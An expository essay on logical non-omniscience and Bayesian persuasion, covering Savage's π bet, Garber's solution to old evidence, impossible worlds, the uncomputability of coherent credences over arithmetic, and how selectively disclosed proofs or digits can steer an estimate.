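# Logical non-omniscience and persuasion by true mathematical facts

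## Why proofs cannot move the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian

Logical non-omniscience is the ordinary condition of knowing some facts without knowing everything that follows from them. A student who has learned arithmetic has all the information she needs to decide whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, but she may still have no idea. Someone who has found its factors can show her with one multiplication that it is not prime, without telling her anything new about the physical world. Persuasion by true mathematical facts becomes possible when he also chooses which theorems and calculations she sees. If he practises selective disclosure, showing only some of the true facts he has and picking them for their effect, she may end up further from the truth than she began, even though he told her nothing false.

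The subject draws on the economic theory of persuasion, on philosophers' work on uncertainty about logic, and on computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem takes to solve. In economists' terms, a sender chooses what to show a receiver, whose beliefs may change in response. A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability from 0 to 1. A receiver with credence 0.9 in rain tomorrow thinks rain very likely, and one with credence 0 has ruled it out.

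According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians hold that credences should obey two core norms. Credences at any one time should satisfy the axioms of probability, and they should change over time by conditioning. On learning E, the reasoner rules out every possibility in which E is false and multiplies the credences in the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The new credence in a hypothesis H is then P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E). For example, someone who learns that a fair die has landed on an even number raises their credence in a six from 1/6 to 1/3.

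### Credence 1 in every theorem

Credences that obey the probability axioms are coherent, and coherence requires more of a person than it seems to. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci, 2018) states the axioms in a form that shows their logical content. Every logical truth has probability 1, no proposition has a negative probability, and if two propositions logically exclude each other, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities.

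It follows that a claim is never more probable than anything it entails. Suppose A entails B. Then A and not-B cannot both be true, so P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B). Since "B or not-B" is a logical truth, P(not-B) = 1 − P(B). No probability exceeds 1, so P(A) + 1 − P(B) ≤ 1, and therefore P(A) ≤ P(B).

Let A be the axioms that a proof uses, for example from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and let T be the theorem it proves. A receiver who is certain of the axioms has P(A) = 1, and since A entails T, she also has P(T) = 1, even if she has not seen the proof and nobody has found it yet. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

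Conditioning on a theorem then achieves nothing:

P(H | T) = P(H and T) / P(T) = P(H) / 1 = P(H).

The middle step holds because "H and not-T" has probability 0, so all of H's probability is on "H and T". T is true in every possibility, so conditioning on T rules none of them out and leaves their probabilities unchanged.

The underlying assumption, which philosophers call logical omniscience, is that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of what she knows. It matters most for logically determined questions, whose answers follow from facts or axioms that the receiver already accepts. The blog essay *Bayesianism in Math* (2021) concludes that a Bayesian agent "has no need to do math". It argues that if the axioms settle a conjecture, its probability is already 0 or 1, and there is nothing to learn. If the conjecture is true under some interpretations of the axioms and false under others,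 its probability can lie strictly between 0 and 1, but new theorems cannot change it because they hold under all the interpretations. Declining to give the conjecture any probability, and bracketing it between claims that are easy to deduce or refute, helps little because those claims all have probability 0 or 1 too.

### Savage's bet on a digit of π

Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, raised this difficulty against his own work. In a passage that the philosopher Ian Hacking quotes at the start of his 1967 paper on the problem, Savage considers a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage's postulates imply that people should act on all the logical implications of what they know, however much labour it takes to find them.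 He asked whether the theory could be amended to allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the digit is a 7. A person who cannot compute the digit might sensibly buy or sell the ticket at $10, since there are ten possible digits and she has no reason to favour any of them. But the axioms permit only a price of $100 or $0. Bayesians often defend the axioms with a Dutch book argument, which shows that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. She pays $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses $5 either way.

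The $10 price fails this test as well. If the digit is a 7, she loses $90 for certain by selling the ticket, and if it is not, she loses $10 for certain by buying it. But the bookmaker must compute the digit to know which side of the bet to take, so her incoherence costs her money only when she faces someone who has done more mathematics than she has.

Scientists run into the same gap. In 1915 Einstein compared his new theory of gravity with an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. His derivations showed that general relativity entailed the irregularity and Newton's theory did not, so he became more confident in general relativity without making any new observation. The philosopher John Earman, whose version of the case the encyclopedia follows, uses it to pose a dilemma for conditioning. If the rule applies only when new evidence comes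 in, it allows arbitrary changes of mind at other times. If Bayesians prevent this by treating "no new evidence" as conditioning on a logical truth, the rule also forbids Einstein's change of mind, which was surely justified.

Many Bayesians reply that omniscience is an ideal that people can only approach. Dogramaci reports an argument for this view from David Christensen. Kelly believes that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one, but she fails to conclude that she is in danger. Christensen argues that this is a failure of rationality, not just a lack of information, and that a thinker with no such failures would be logically omniscient. Dogramaci thinks this generalizes too quickly. Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, but most people have no interest in most theorems, and deriving them would only clutter their minds. He adds that "calculate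 faster" is advice for becoming a fast calculator and has nothing to do with being rational. He also asks whether it was irrational to be less than certain of Fermat's last theorem before there was a proof, or even afterwards, since the first proof Andrew Wiles presented in public had an error.

Dogramaci seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, at least about what rationality demands of people with finite time. But the dispute matters little for persuasion, because a sender's actual receiver is not omniscient, even if omniscience is the right ideal. To describe her beliefs, we need a weaker standard than the full probability axioms, such as Hacking's suggestion that the axioms bind a person only where she knows the relevant logical facts.

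### The standard model of persuasion

Economists have an exact theory of how a sender can influence a rational receiver by controlling what she learns. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) describes the model in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) as perhaps the most basic in this large literature. Their leading example is a prosecutor (the sender) and a judge (the receiver). Both start with credence 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the just verdict, so she convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 0.5 and acquits otherwise. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He designs the investigation by choosing which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows what he chose, and he must report the result honestly.

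The judge always acquits if there is no investigation. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts every guilty defendant and nobody else, which is 30% of all cases. The prosecutor does best with a test between these two extremes. It always comes back "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and for an innocent one it comes back "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" with probability 4/7. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones test "guilty". A "guilty" result therefore raises the judge's credence in guilt to 30/60 = 0.5, just enough to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get as many convictions as he could.

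Averaged over the possible results, the judge's credence in guilt after the investigation must equal her credence before it. Here 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. This holds because the probability of a result times the credence in guilt given that result is the probability of both together, and these joint probabilities add up to the prior probability of guilt. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayesian rationality places no other restriction on the spread of the judge's later beliefs. The prosecutor gains by spreading her beliefs unevenly. She would acquit at 0.3 anyway, so he loses nothing when her credence drops to 0, and those drops allow it to rise to 0.5 in the larger number of cases. For any starting credence below 0.5, the highest conviction rate he can get is twice that credence.

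The prosecutor's commitment to report whatever he finds is a strong assumption, but Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes stay the same if he can conceal results, provided that whatever he discloses is verifiable and the judge knows which investigation he ran. In the many settings where a sender cannot commit at all, the gain they calculate for a sender who can commit is still an upper bound on his gain.

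Now the question is the 87,653rd digit of π instead of the defendant's guilt, and the sender wants the receiver to think it is a 7. Kamenica and Gentzkow's receiver starts with some positive credence in every state of the world. For an omniscient receiver, this question has only one state, the digit's actual value, so her prior in it is 1 and Bayes's rule keeps it at 1 whatever the message. Her later credences average to her prior, as the rule requires, because each of them equals it. The highest "conviction rate" is 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it is not, and the sender cannot change it.

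The receiver could assign a prior of 0.1 to the digit being a 7 and update as in the courtroom. This works well enough if the message is something like a report from an unreliable calculator, because she can estimate how often such calculators go wrong. It works much less well if the message is a theorem. To update on the theorem, she needs to know how likely the sender would be to show it if the digit were a 7 and how likely if it were not. Arithmetic rules out one of those cases, and the standard axioms provide no guidance about a case that is impossible under them. It is also no longer obvious that her average later credence has to equal her prior.

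### Proofs, lemmas and parts of computations

A sender's influence on a receiver who is not logically omniscient depends a good deal on what he shows her. He might give her a full proof of the answer, a lemma (a proved result that bears on the question without settling it), or part of a computation that would settle the question if completed.

If the receiver can check a full proof, the sender cannot use it to mislead her about that answer. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the primes, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he released it as roughly 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain them. Hardly anyone could read all of it, but the code is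 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, so a receiver who can run the checker and trusts it need not ask why Alpöge wanted her to believe the result. Wiles's first audience lacked this protection because his argument was flawed and they had no machine to check it.

A sender who wants to mislead must use lemmas and parts of computations instead. Whether a result counts as a lemma depends on the question. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 70 million apart. His result fully proves that some such bound exists, but it is only a lemma for the twin prime conjecture that infinitely many pairs are exactly 2 apart. Garrabrant and colleagues write that Zhang's result tempted them to raise their credence in the conjecture, and they ask how large the increase should be. Probability theory implies an increase of zero for a logically omniscient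 reasoner and doesn't specify one for anyone else.

This lets a sender choose which true facts to report. If he wants the receiver to believe the conjecture, he can show her how the bound has fallen from 70 million to 600, then to 246 in 2014 and 186 in September 2026. If he wants her to doubt it, he can tell her that present methods get the bound down only to 6, even granting a powerful unproved hypothesis, and that a structural obstacle keeps them from reaching 2. Weijie Su, the statistician who reached 186 with the help of AI, explained this to Han Yangmei (2026) in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, an interview for China Science Daily. Both accounts are accurate, and a receiver who hears only one will probably end up with a different credence from one who hears only the other.

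The sender's advantage is easier to measure when he shows only part of a computation. Suppose a logical formula has 20 true-or-false variables, so its truth table has 1,048,576 rows. The formula is a logical truth only if it is true in every row, and it is false in exactly one. The sender can show the receiver a million rows in which it is true and let her check as many as she likes, and she will find no errors. If she takes these rows for a fair sample, she will become nearly certain that the formula is a logical truth, while an omniscient reasoner gives that claim credence 0. She could check the row that refutes it in a few seconds, but it is among the 48,576 he withheld.

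## How to give probabilities to a reasoner who has not drawn every conclusion

Working through a proof often changes a receiver's credences, and a theory of those credences should predict by how much. The main proposals keep the probability axioms in some form but drop part of the requirement that she respect every logical truth. They drop different parts, so they disagree about what happens to her credences when a sender shows her a lemma. The standard test is Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit, which raised his confidence in general relativity without any new observation.

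### The problem of old evidence

Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts a little with each orbit. Newton's theory left about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) of this shift per century unexplained. Let H be general relativity and E the unexplained shift. Einstein was already certain of E in 1915, so P(E) = 1. In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that P(H | E) then equals P(H), just as it does when E is a theorem. Glymour thought this absurd, because scientists argue from old evidence all the time. For example, Newton supported universal gravitation with laws of planetary motion that Kepler had published decades earlier.

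In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Garber distinguishes two problems. The first is why Einstein became more confident in his theory in 1915. The second is why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence for a physicist today, who has known both the theory and the orbit for years and whose confidence no longer changes when she thinks about them. Garber suggests that the orbit counts as evidence for her because, if she had not known about it, learning of it would have raised her credence in the theory. This does not explain why Einstein's confidence actually rose.

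According to Garber, Einstein became more confident in H because he learned that H entails E. To support this, Garber contrasts Einstein with a theorist who builds a hypothesis specifically to yield a known fact and knows from the start that it will. That fact shouldn't make her more confident later, because she took it into account when she set her first credence. Old evidence raises confidence only when the reasoner discovers that the hypothesis entails it, and a logically omniscient reasoner never makes such discoveries.

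### Coherence as a goal, or only as far as one knows

The statistician I. J. Good proposed that probabilities can change through thinking alone. He called them evolving and later dynamic probabilities, and applied the idea to computer chess, where a machine revises its evaluation of a position by calculating further. As far as Garber knows, Good never set out the proposal systematically, so Garber reconstructs it, treating coherence as a goal that the reasoner works towards. When she learns that H entails E, she sets P(E | H) to 1 and adjusts her other credences until they are coherent again.

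This does not settle which way her credence in H should move. General relativity also predicts that starlight bends by a certain amount near the Sun, which nobody had measured in 1915. Suppose a receiver has credence 0.4 in the theory and 0.3 in the conjunction of the theory and the predicted bending. A sender then derives the bending from the theory, so the two credences must become equal. Good's rule allows her to lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or raise both to 0.6.

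The problem is worse with Mercury. E was already certain, so P(E | H) was 1 before Einstein did the calculation, and the rule requires no change. It therefore doesn't account for the case that needs explaining.

Hacking's 1967 proposal applies the probability axioms only where a person knows the relevant logical facts, so before the derivation a receiver can be unsure whether general relativity (H) yields Mercury's orbit (E) without breaking any rule. After the derivation, she must keep P(H) no higher than P(E), which she already does because P(E) is already 1. The proposal therefore allows Einstein to become more confident in general relativity after the derivation, but does not predict that he will.

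Hacking's approach does allow a prediction, though, because it lets the reasoner give the entailment itself a credence between 0 and 1 and then condition on it. Richard Pettigrew has since developed this idea. He replaces the logically possible worlds with those the reasoner has not yet ruled out, and argues that the usual betting arguments for the probability axioms support only this weaker standard. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, calls Hacking's and Pettigrew's answer to the omniscience objection compelling. Garber objected that Hacking's version brings the difficult notion of knowledge into the theory and gives up much of the mathematics that made coherence useful.

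### A separate sentence for "H entails E"

Garber's own solution starts from how scientists use Bayesian methods. They pick a few hypotheses and pieces of evidence that matter to their problem and treat each as a unit, rather than assigning credences to every sentence in an ideal language of science. Garber compares this approach to using a hand-held calculator, and contrasts it with building a scientific robot that has a view on everything.

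He then adds "H entails E" to the list as another unit. The reasoner understands the sentence, but the probability axioms see no structure inside it. Coherence now requires certainty only about truths that depend on words like "and", "or" and "not", such as "E or not-E". Garber adds one rule so that the new sentence behaves like an entailment:

P(H and E and "H entails E") = P(H and "H entails E").

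The reasoner gives zero credence to the combination in which H is true, H entails E, and E is false. Garber proves that a reasoner can obey this rule and the probability axioms while remaining uncertain about almost every entailment.

She can be certain of E, the orbit, without knowing that H entails it. If she is certain of E, she must also be certain that either H is false or E is true, but that would hold even if H were a theory about the digestion of cows. For H to entail E, the orbit must follow from the theory.

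If we apply the numbers from Garber's example to Mercury, the receiver is certain of the orbit and divides her credence as follows.

| | The theory entails the orbit | The theory does not entail the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| General relativity is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| General relativity is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Her credence in general relativity is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and her credence that the theory entails the orbit is also 0.4. When she sees the derivation, she conditions on the entailment, which removes the right-hand column. Her new credence in the theory is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If she had learned instead that the theory does not entail the orbit, her credence in the theory would have dropped to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

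Garber shows that the derivation raises her credence in H exactly when she thought the entailment more likely if H is true than if H is false. Here those probabilities are 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17, so the derivation raises her credence. Another receiver might suspect that theories that get Mercury right have usually been adjusted to fit it. Suppose she assigns 0.1 to the cell where the table has 0.3, and 0.3 to each of the other three. Her credence in H also starts at 0.4, but the same derivation lowers it to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. To predict a lemma's effect, a sender therefore needs to know the receiver's credences as well as the mathematics.

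Garber's treatment also restores the averaging rule from the courtroom. If the first receiver will learn whether the derivation succeeds, her expected credence afterwards is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × (0.1/0.6) = 0.4, the same as her starting credence. The rule fails if the sender speaks only when the derivation succeeds and she does not update on his silence. By her own estimates, her credence then rises to 0.75 with probability 0.4 and stays at 0.4 with probability 0.6, an average of 0.54.

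The method works in pure mathematics too. In a comment under Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), the philosopher David Corfield imagines someone who has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off and is 50% sure it is right. A friend points out that with the height set to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. She already knew the area of a ring, but not that her formula agrees with it. A correct formula would certainly pass this test, and she had given credence 0.1 to her formula being wrong but passing anyway. Her credence that it is right rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), about 83%.

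### Objections to Garber, and later repairs

Garber shows that a coherent reasoner can respond to the derivation as Einstein did, but not that she should. He says he could not find any illuminating description of the circumstances in which the entailment ought to raise her credence, and he leaves it to historians to check whether Einstein's prior credences were of the right kind.

Another objection is that his model treats the wrong thing as evidence. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Eells starts from the standard definition, on which E confirms a theory for a person if and only if her credence in the theory given E is higher than her unconditional credence in the theory. By that definition, Mercury's orbit still confirms nothing for someone who already knows it, and in the model the confirmation comes from a logical discovery instead. Eells and John Earman both raised this objection.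 Physicists continue to cite the orbit itself as evidence for general relativity, long after the derivation stopped surprising anyone.

This objection seems right about evidence, and Garber had already treated that question separately with his story about what today's physicist would have believed. The objection is much weaker against his account of how a proof changes someone's mind, which is the part that matters for persuasion. Glymour agreed that discovering a logical connection was what counted, but he thought the interesting question was what kind of connection makes evidence relevant, and that the change in credences was at best a by-product.

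Later writers tried to derive the increase from assumptions that are easier to defend. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson drop the requirement of strict entailment and bring in a rival theory. Let X be the statement that general relativity adequately explains the orbit, and Y the statement that its best competitor does. They assume that a scientist would have more credence in general relativity if it alone explained the orbit than if only the competitor did or if neither did. They also assume that if both explained it, she would have more credence in general relativity than if only the competitor did, and at least as much as if neither did. It follows that learning X raises her credence, because her credence given X is a weighted average of her credences in the two cases where X holds, and neither of these is lower than her credence in any case where X fails. The proof is short because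 the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, which is a weakness. But the assumptions are only comparisons, so a scientist could plausibly accept them without having exact numbers.

A sender may also have a reason to hide the rival theory's explanation. If the receiver would be less impressed on hearing that both theories explain the orbit, a sender who has worked out both explanations can show her only the one from general relativity.

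Jan Sprenger's repair uses the probability that Mercury's orbit would have had for a scientist who did not take it for granted. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this helps. There are 1,000 equally likely cases, and general relativity is true in 200 of them. It would explain the shift in Mercury's orbit in half of the cases where it is true and half of the cases where it is false. If it is true and explains the shift, the shift is certain to occur. Otherwise the shift has probability 0.1.

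The shift then occurs in 100 cases where the theory is true and explains it, in 10 where the theory is true and does not, and in 80 where the theory is false. Someone who knows only about the shift has credence 110/190, or 0.58, in the theory. If she then learns that the theory explains it, she sets aside the 10 cases and half of the 80, and her credence rises to 100/140, or 0.71.

The increase comes from how surprising the orbit would otherwise be, without any direct assumption that explaining it is a good sign. But someone has to supply the 0.1, and Garber had already asked how anyone could say exactly what a person's credences would have been if she had not known a fact she has known for years.

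### Smaller sets of sentences and impossible worlds

Haim Gaifman proposed in 2004 that, to be coherent, a reasoner's credences need to respect only the logical relations she can establish within a restricted set of sentences. If the set includes general relativity and Mercury's orbit but not the long chain of equations between them, her credences do not yet have to respect the entailment. A sender who takes her through the derivation adds the missing sentences, and her credences must then fit the larger set.

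This is a natural picture of learning from a proof, and it shows how much power the sender has, since he can decide which sentences she considers next. But coherence over the larger set only requires that the theory be no more probable than the orbit, which was already certain. For the bending of starlight, coherence leaves the same choices as Good's rule. To get Einstein's increase, the set must also include a sentence like Garber's, with its own credence.

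A different approach keeps the ordinary rules of probability but enlarges the range of possibilities. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1975 that a person who is not logically omniscient can consider "impossible worlds", which look possible to her although logic rules them out. For the 87,653rd digit of π, she might consider ten worlds, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and give each credence 0.1, although nine of them are impossible. If a sender proves to her that the digit is odd, she rules out the five worlds with even digits, and her credence in a 7 doubles to 0.2.

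We can read Garber's table in the same way. General relativity entails the orbit, so the right-hand column consists of impossible worlds, to which the receiver gives a total credence of 0.6. The derivation eliminates these worlds, and she conditions as usual.

The difficulty is deciding which impossible worlds to allow. If every set of sentences counts as a world, some worlds will make "A and B" true and A false, and the model no longer describes anything like reasoning. If every world must instead contain whatever follows from its sentences by one obvious step of logic, it must also contain whatever follows by any number of such steps. Even a million-line proof consists of obvious steps, so no world remains in which its conclusion fails, and the receiver is omniscient again. A workable model has to draw a line somewhere between these extremes, for example by the number of steps she can follow,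 and logic alone doesn't determine where that line should be.

### Measuring how incoherent someone is

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, object to weakening coherence on two grounds. The gaps in a real person's reasoning need not match the ones that Garber or Gaifman allows, and none of Garber, Gaifman or Hacking explains how she should make decisions with her modified credences. Seidenfeld and his colleagues instead keep the strict standard of coherence and measure how far she falls short of it, building on work they began in 1999.

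The measure divides the loss a bookmaker can guarantee by a sum representing the size of the bets. The person who paid $75 and $30 for two tickets, exactly one of which would pay $100, could lose at most $75 on one and $30 on the other. Dividing her certain loss of $5 by the $105 total gives a rate of just under 5%. For a single claim that logic settles, the three statisticians prefer to divide by the stake, which makes the rate the distance between her credence and the right answer. A credence of 0.4 that general relativity entails the orbit is 0.6 away from the truth, which is also the credence she had placed on impossible worlds.

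They prove that an incoherent reasoner can still use Bayes's rule to price certain bets without increasing her guaranteed rate of loss. Suppose the receiver in Garber's example is careless, and her credences in the right-hand column add up to 0.5 instead of 0.6. She is asked to price a bet on general relativity that will be called off if the theory turns out not to entail the orbit. She can quote 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, as a coherent person would, and that rate will not rise. They warn that this result is about bets made in advance and does not settle what she should believe after seeing the derivation.

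Their main example shows how someone could learn a digit of π from data. If a square fits exactly inside a circle, a point chosen at random in the circle lands in the square with probability 2/π. A statistician who doesn't know the sixth decimal of π can't calculate this probability precisely. The example uses Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an imagined assistant who withholds information from the statistician on her own instructions. The Stooge tells her only whether each point landed in some unnamed region, so she can treat the probability as unknown without contradicting herself. After 10¹⁶ points, of which a fraction 0.63661977236 landed in the region, she is more than 99.9% sure that the probability lies in a range narrow enough to fix the sixth decimal of π as 2.

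Seidenfeld and colleagues doubt that she could always describe what she knows precisely enough to instruct the Stooge. Their own method doesn't need him. She can know that the region is the inscribed square, start from an incoherent prior, and still apply Bayes's rule. Her credences will almost surely converge to 2/π, and her incoherence will shrink to zero. But the proof assumes that the points are random and independent, so a sender who chose which points to report could lead her to a different number.

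### Why no algorithm can be coherent with all of arithmetic

No algorithm can calculate coherent credences for every sentence of arithmetic, so a faster computer would not solve the receiver's problem. Such credences do exist, and *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) proves that even a much richer language than arithmetic has suitable ones. For Peano arithmetic, Yuan describes them as probabilities over the different structures in which the axioms hold.

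Credences are computable if some algorithm can calculate them to any desired accuracy. π is computable in this sense because a program can produce as many of its digits as we ask for, even though nobody can write them all down. Lopez-Wild takes the assumption that an agent's credences are computable as the weakest realistic limit on what the agent can do, since it sets no bound on time or memory. The result about arithmetic comes from classical logic. The axioms refute a sentence if they prove its negation, and we assume that they are consistent, meaning that they never prove and refute the same sentence.

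**No algorithm gives an answer for every sentence of arithmetic, always answering "yes" if Peano arithmetic proves the sentence and "no" if Peano arithmetic refutes it.**

The algorithm may give any answer for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, so the result is stronger than the familiar fact that no algorithm can decide which sentences are provable. Searching for a proof and a refutation side by side is not a counterexample, because the search never ends for some sentences.

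Suppose, for contradiction, that there is such an algorithm, S. A technique of Gödel's lets us write a sentence D that is provably equivalent to "S answers no when given D". S must stop with an answer when run on D, and since Peano arithmetic can verify any finished computation step by step, its axioms prove which answer S gives. If the answer is "no", the axioms therefore prove D, and S should have answered "yes". If the answer is "yes", the axioms refute D, and S should have answered "no". S is wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm exists.

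Suppose that someone's credences were both computable and coherent with Peano arithmetic. She would have credence 1 in every provable sentence and 0 in every refutable one. We could calculate her credence in any sentence to within 0.25 and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5 and "no" otherwise. This algorithm would always give an answer, which would be "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every refutable one. No algorithm can do that, so no computable credences are coherent with Peano arithmetic, however long the computation runs.

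The argument also shows how badly her credences must fail. If we calculate them to within 0.01, the same test still has to go wrong somewhere, so she either gives some provable sentence a credence below 0.51 or gives some refutable sentence a credence of at least 0.49. If her credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, then in both cases her credence in some theorem is at most 0.51. If we prove that theorem to her and an algorithm still sets her credences afterward, the argument applies to the new algorithm and produces another such theorem.

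The result concerns a single algorithm that covers every sentence of arithmetic. It does not rule out coherence over a finite list of sentences, because a finite table of credences is always computable, even if nobody knows which numbers to put in it. It also does not affect the coherence Garber requires, since truth tables can identify every sentence he counts as a logical truth. Finally, it allows credences that change over time and become coherent only in the limit, as in the logical induction algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues.

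Lopez-Wild argues that a norm cannot bind real agents if no computable agent could satisfy it, even in principle. By that standard, coherence with all of arithmetic is not a norm for anyone whose thinking an algorithm could reproduce. This objection is stronger than Savage's complaint about the effort of computing digits of π, because no amount of computing would achieve that coherence.

The result means that a sender need never run out of theorems that would surprise such a receiver. If he knows her algorithm, he can construct one by writing down D and running the algorithm on it. The record of that computation supplies the proof. But D is an artificial sentence about her algorithm, and she may not care about it. The result by itself does not let him change her credence in a conjecture he chooses.

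## Steering an estimate by showing chosen parts of a calculation

A sender has much more control when the receiver is estimating a quantity piece by piece, such as a long sum of which she has seen only some terms. How far he can shift her estimate depends on the rule she uses to turn part of a calculation into an estimate of the whole. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes what a good rule would look like. It calls such a rule a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it has a valid proof, a heuristic estimator always returns a number, even when it has no arguments.

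### The presumption of independence

Suppose the receiver has probabilities for A and B but knows nothing about how they are related. Under the presumption of independence, she multiplies the two to get the probability of both, and revises the result if she later learns of a connection.

Twin primes are an example. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. This number grows without limit, and presuming independence again gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1. Someone may then point out that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, all the known corrections raise the estimated number of pairs by about 30%.

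A new argument can also overturn the estimate. The same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that x and x + 1 are both prime for infinitely many whole numbers x. But one of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. A sender who knows this and keeps quiet leaves the receiver certain of something false. As Christiano and colleagues point out, these probabilities account for chance but not for the possibility that someone will notice an overlooked connection.

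They also list properties that a good estimator should have. The estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. If a quantity can be proved non-negative, there should be an argument that keeps its estimate from going negative. Irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, nor should repeating or rearranging arguments. A sender can therefore influence such an estimator only by choosing which arguments to show.

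Christiano and his co-authors knew of no estimator with all these properties. Their best candidate uses the correlations given in the arguments and treats the others as zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has a correlation of 0.9 with both X and Z. With no arguments, the estimator estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6. If a sender points out both correlations but not the one between X and Z, the estimate drops to −1.2, although the average of a square cannot be negative.

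### The digits of twenty square roots

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a sum small enough to follow by hand. The sum adds up the sixth digit after the decimal point in the square root of each whole number from 101 to 120. Before calculating anything, the receiver has no reason to favour any digit from 0 to 9, so she expects an average of 4.5 and estimates the total as 20 × 4.5 = 90.

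The square root of 101 is 10.049875…, so its sixth digit is 5. A proof of this replaces one 4.5 with a 5 and raises her estimate to 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings it back to 90. Once she has seen all twenty proofs, she has the true sum, 78. The digits are, in order:

5, 4, 1, 9, 0, 0, 0, 4, 6, 8, 3, 5, 5, 8, 5, 9, 3, 0, 2, 1

If she sees them in this order, her estimate always stays between 77 and 91. The 2024 paper covers only this case, and the rest of this example adds a selective sender. The receiver is naive, in that she checks and accepts each proof but does not ask why the sender chose it or what he left out.

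Each proof changes her estimate by the proven digit minus 4.5. A sender who wants a high estimate therefore proves only the nine digits that are 5 or more. They add up to 60, and she still counts the other eleven as 4.5 each, so her estimate is 60 + 49.5 = 109.5. Proving just the two 9s and one of the 8s raises her estimate from 90 to 102.5, nearly two-thirds of the way to 109.5. If he wants a low estimate, he proves only the other eleven digits, which add up to 18, so her estimate is 18 + 40.5 = 58.5.

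| Digits he proves | Her estimate | Her estimate if she takes them for a fair sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | – |
| 9, 9 and 8 | 102.5 | 173.3 |
| The nine that are 5 or more | 109.5 | 133.3 |
| The eleven that are 4 or less | 58.5 | 32.7 |
| All twenty | 78 | 78 |

The nine high digits exceed their default values by a total of 19.5, and the eleven low ones fall short by 31.5, so the true sum is 90 + 19.5 − 31.5 = 78. Because the sender hides the low digits, the receiver's estimate rises from 90 to 109.5, which is 31.5 too high. Her original guess was only 12 too high.

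The last column shows that she would do much worse if she generalized from the digits she saw. The digits 9, 9 and 8 average about 8.7, and twenty digits with that average would add up to about 173. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) rules out generalizing in this way. Suppose a function takes n binary digits as input, and the default estimate of its average output is 0. The estimator then checks a hundred inputs and finds that the output is 1 on each. The new estimate should be 100/2ⁿ rather than 1, because without an argument about the function's structure, those hundred inputs are no guide to the rest. The million true rows of the truth table described earlier would not have misled a receiver who followed this rule.

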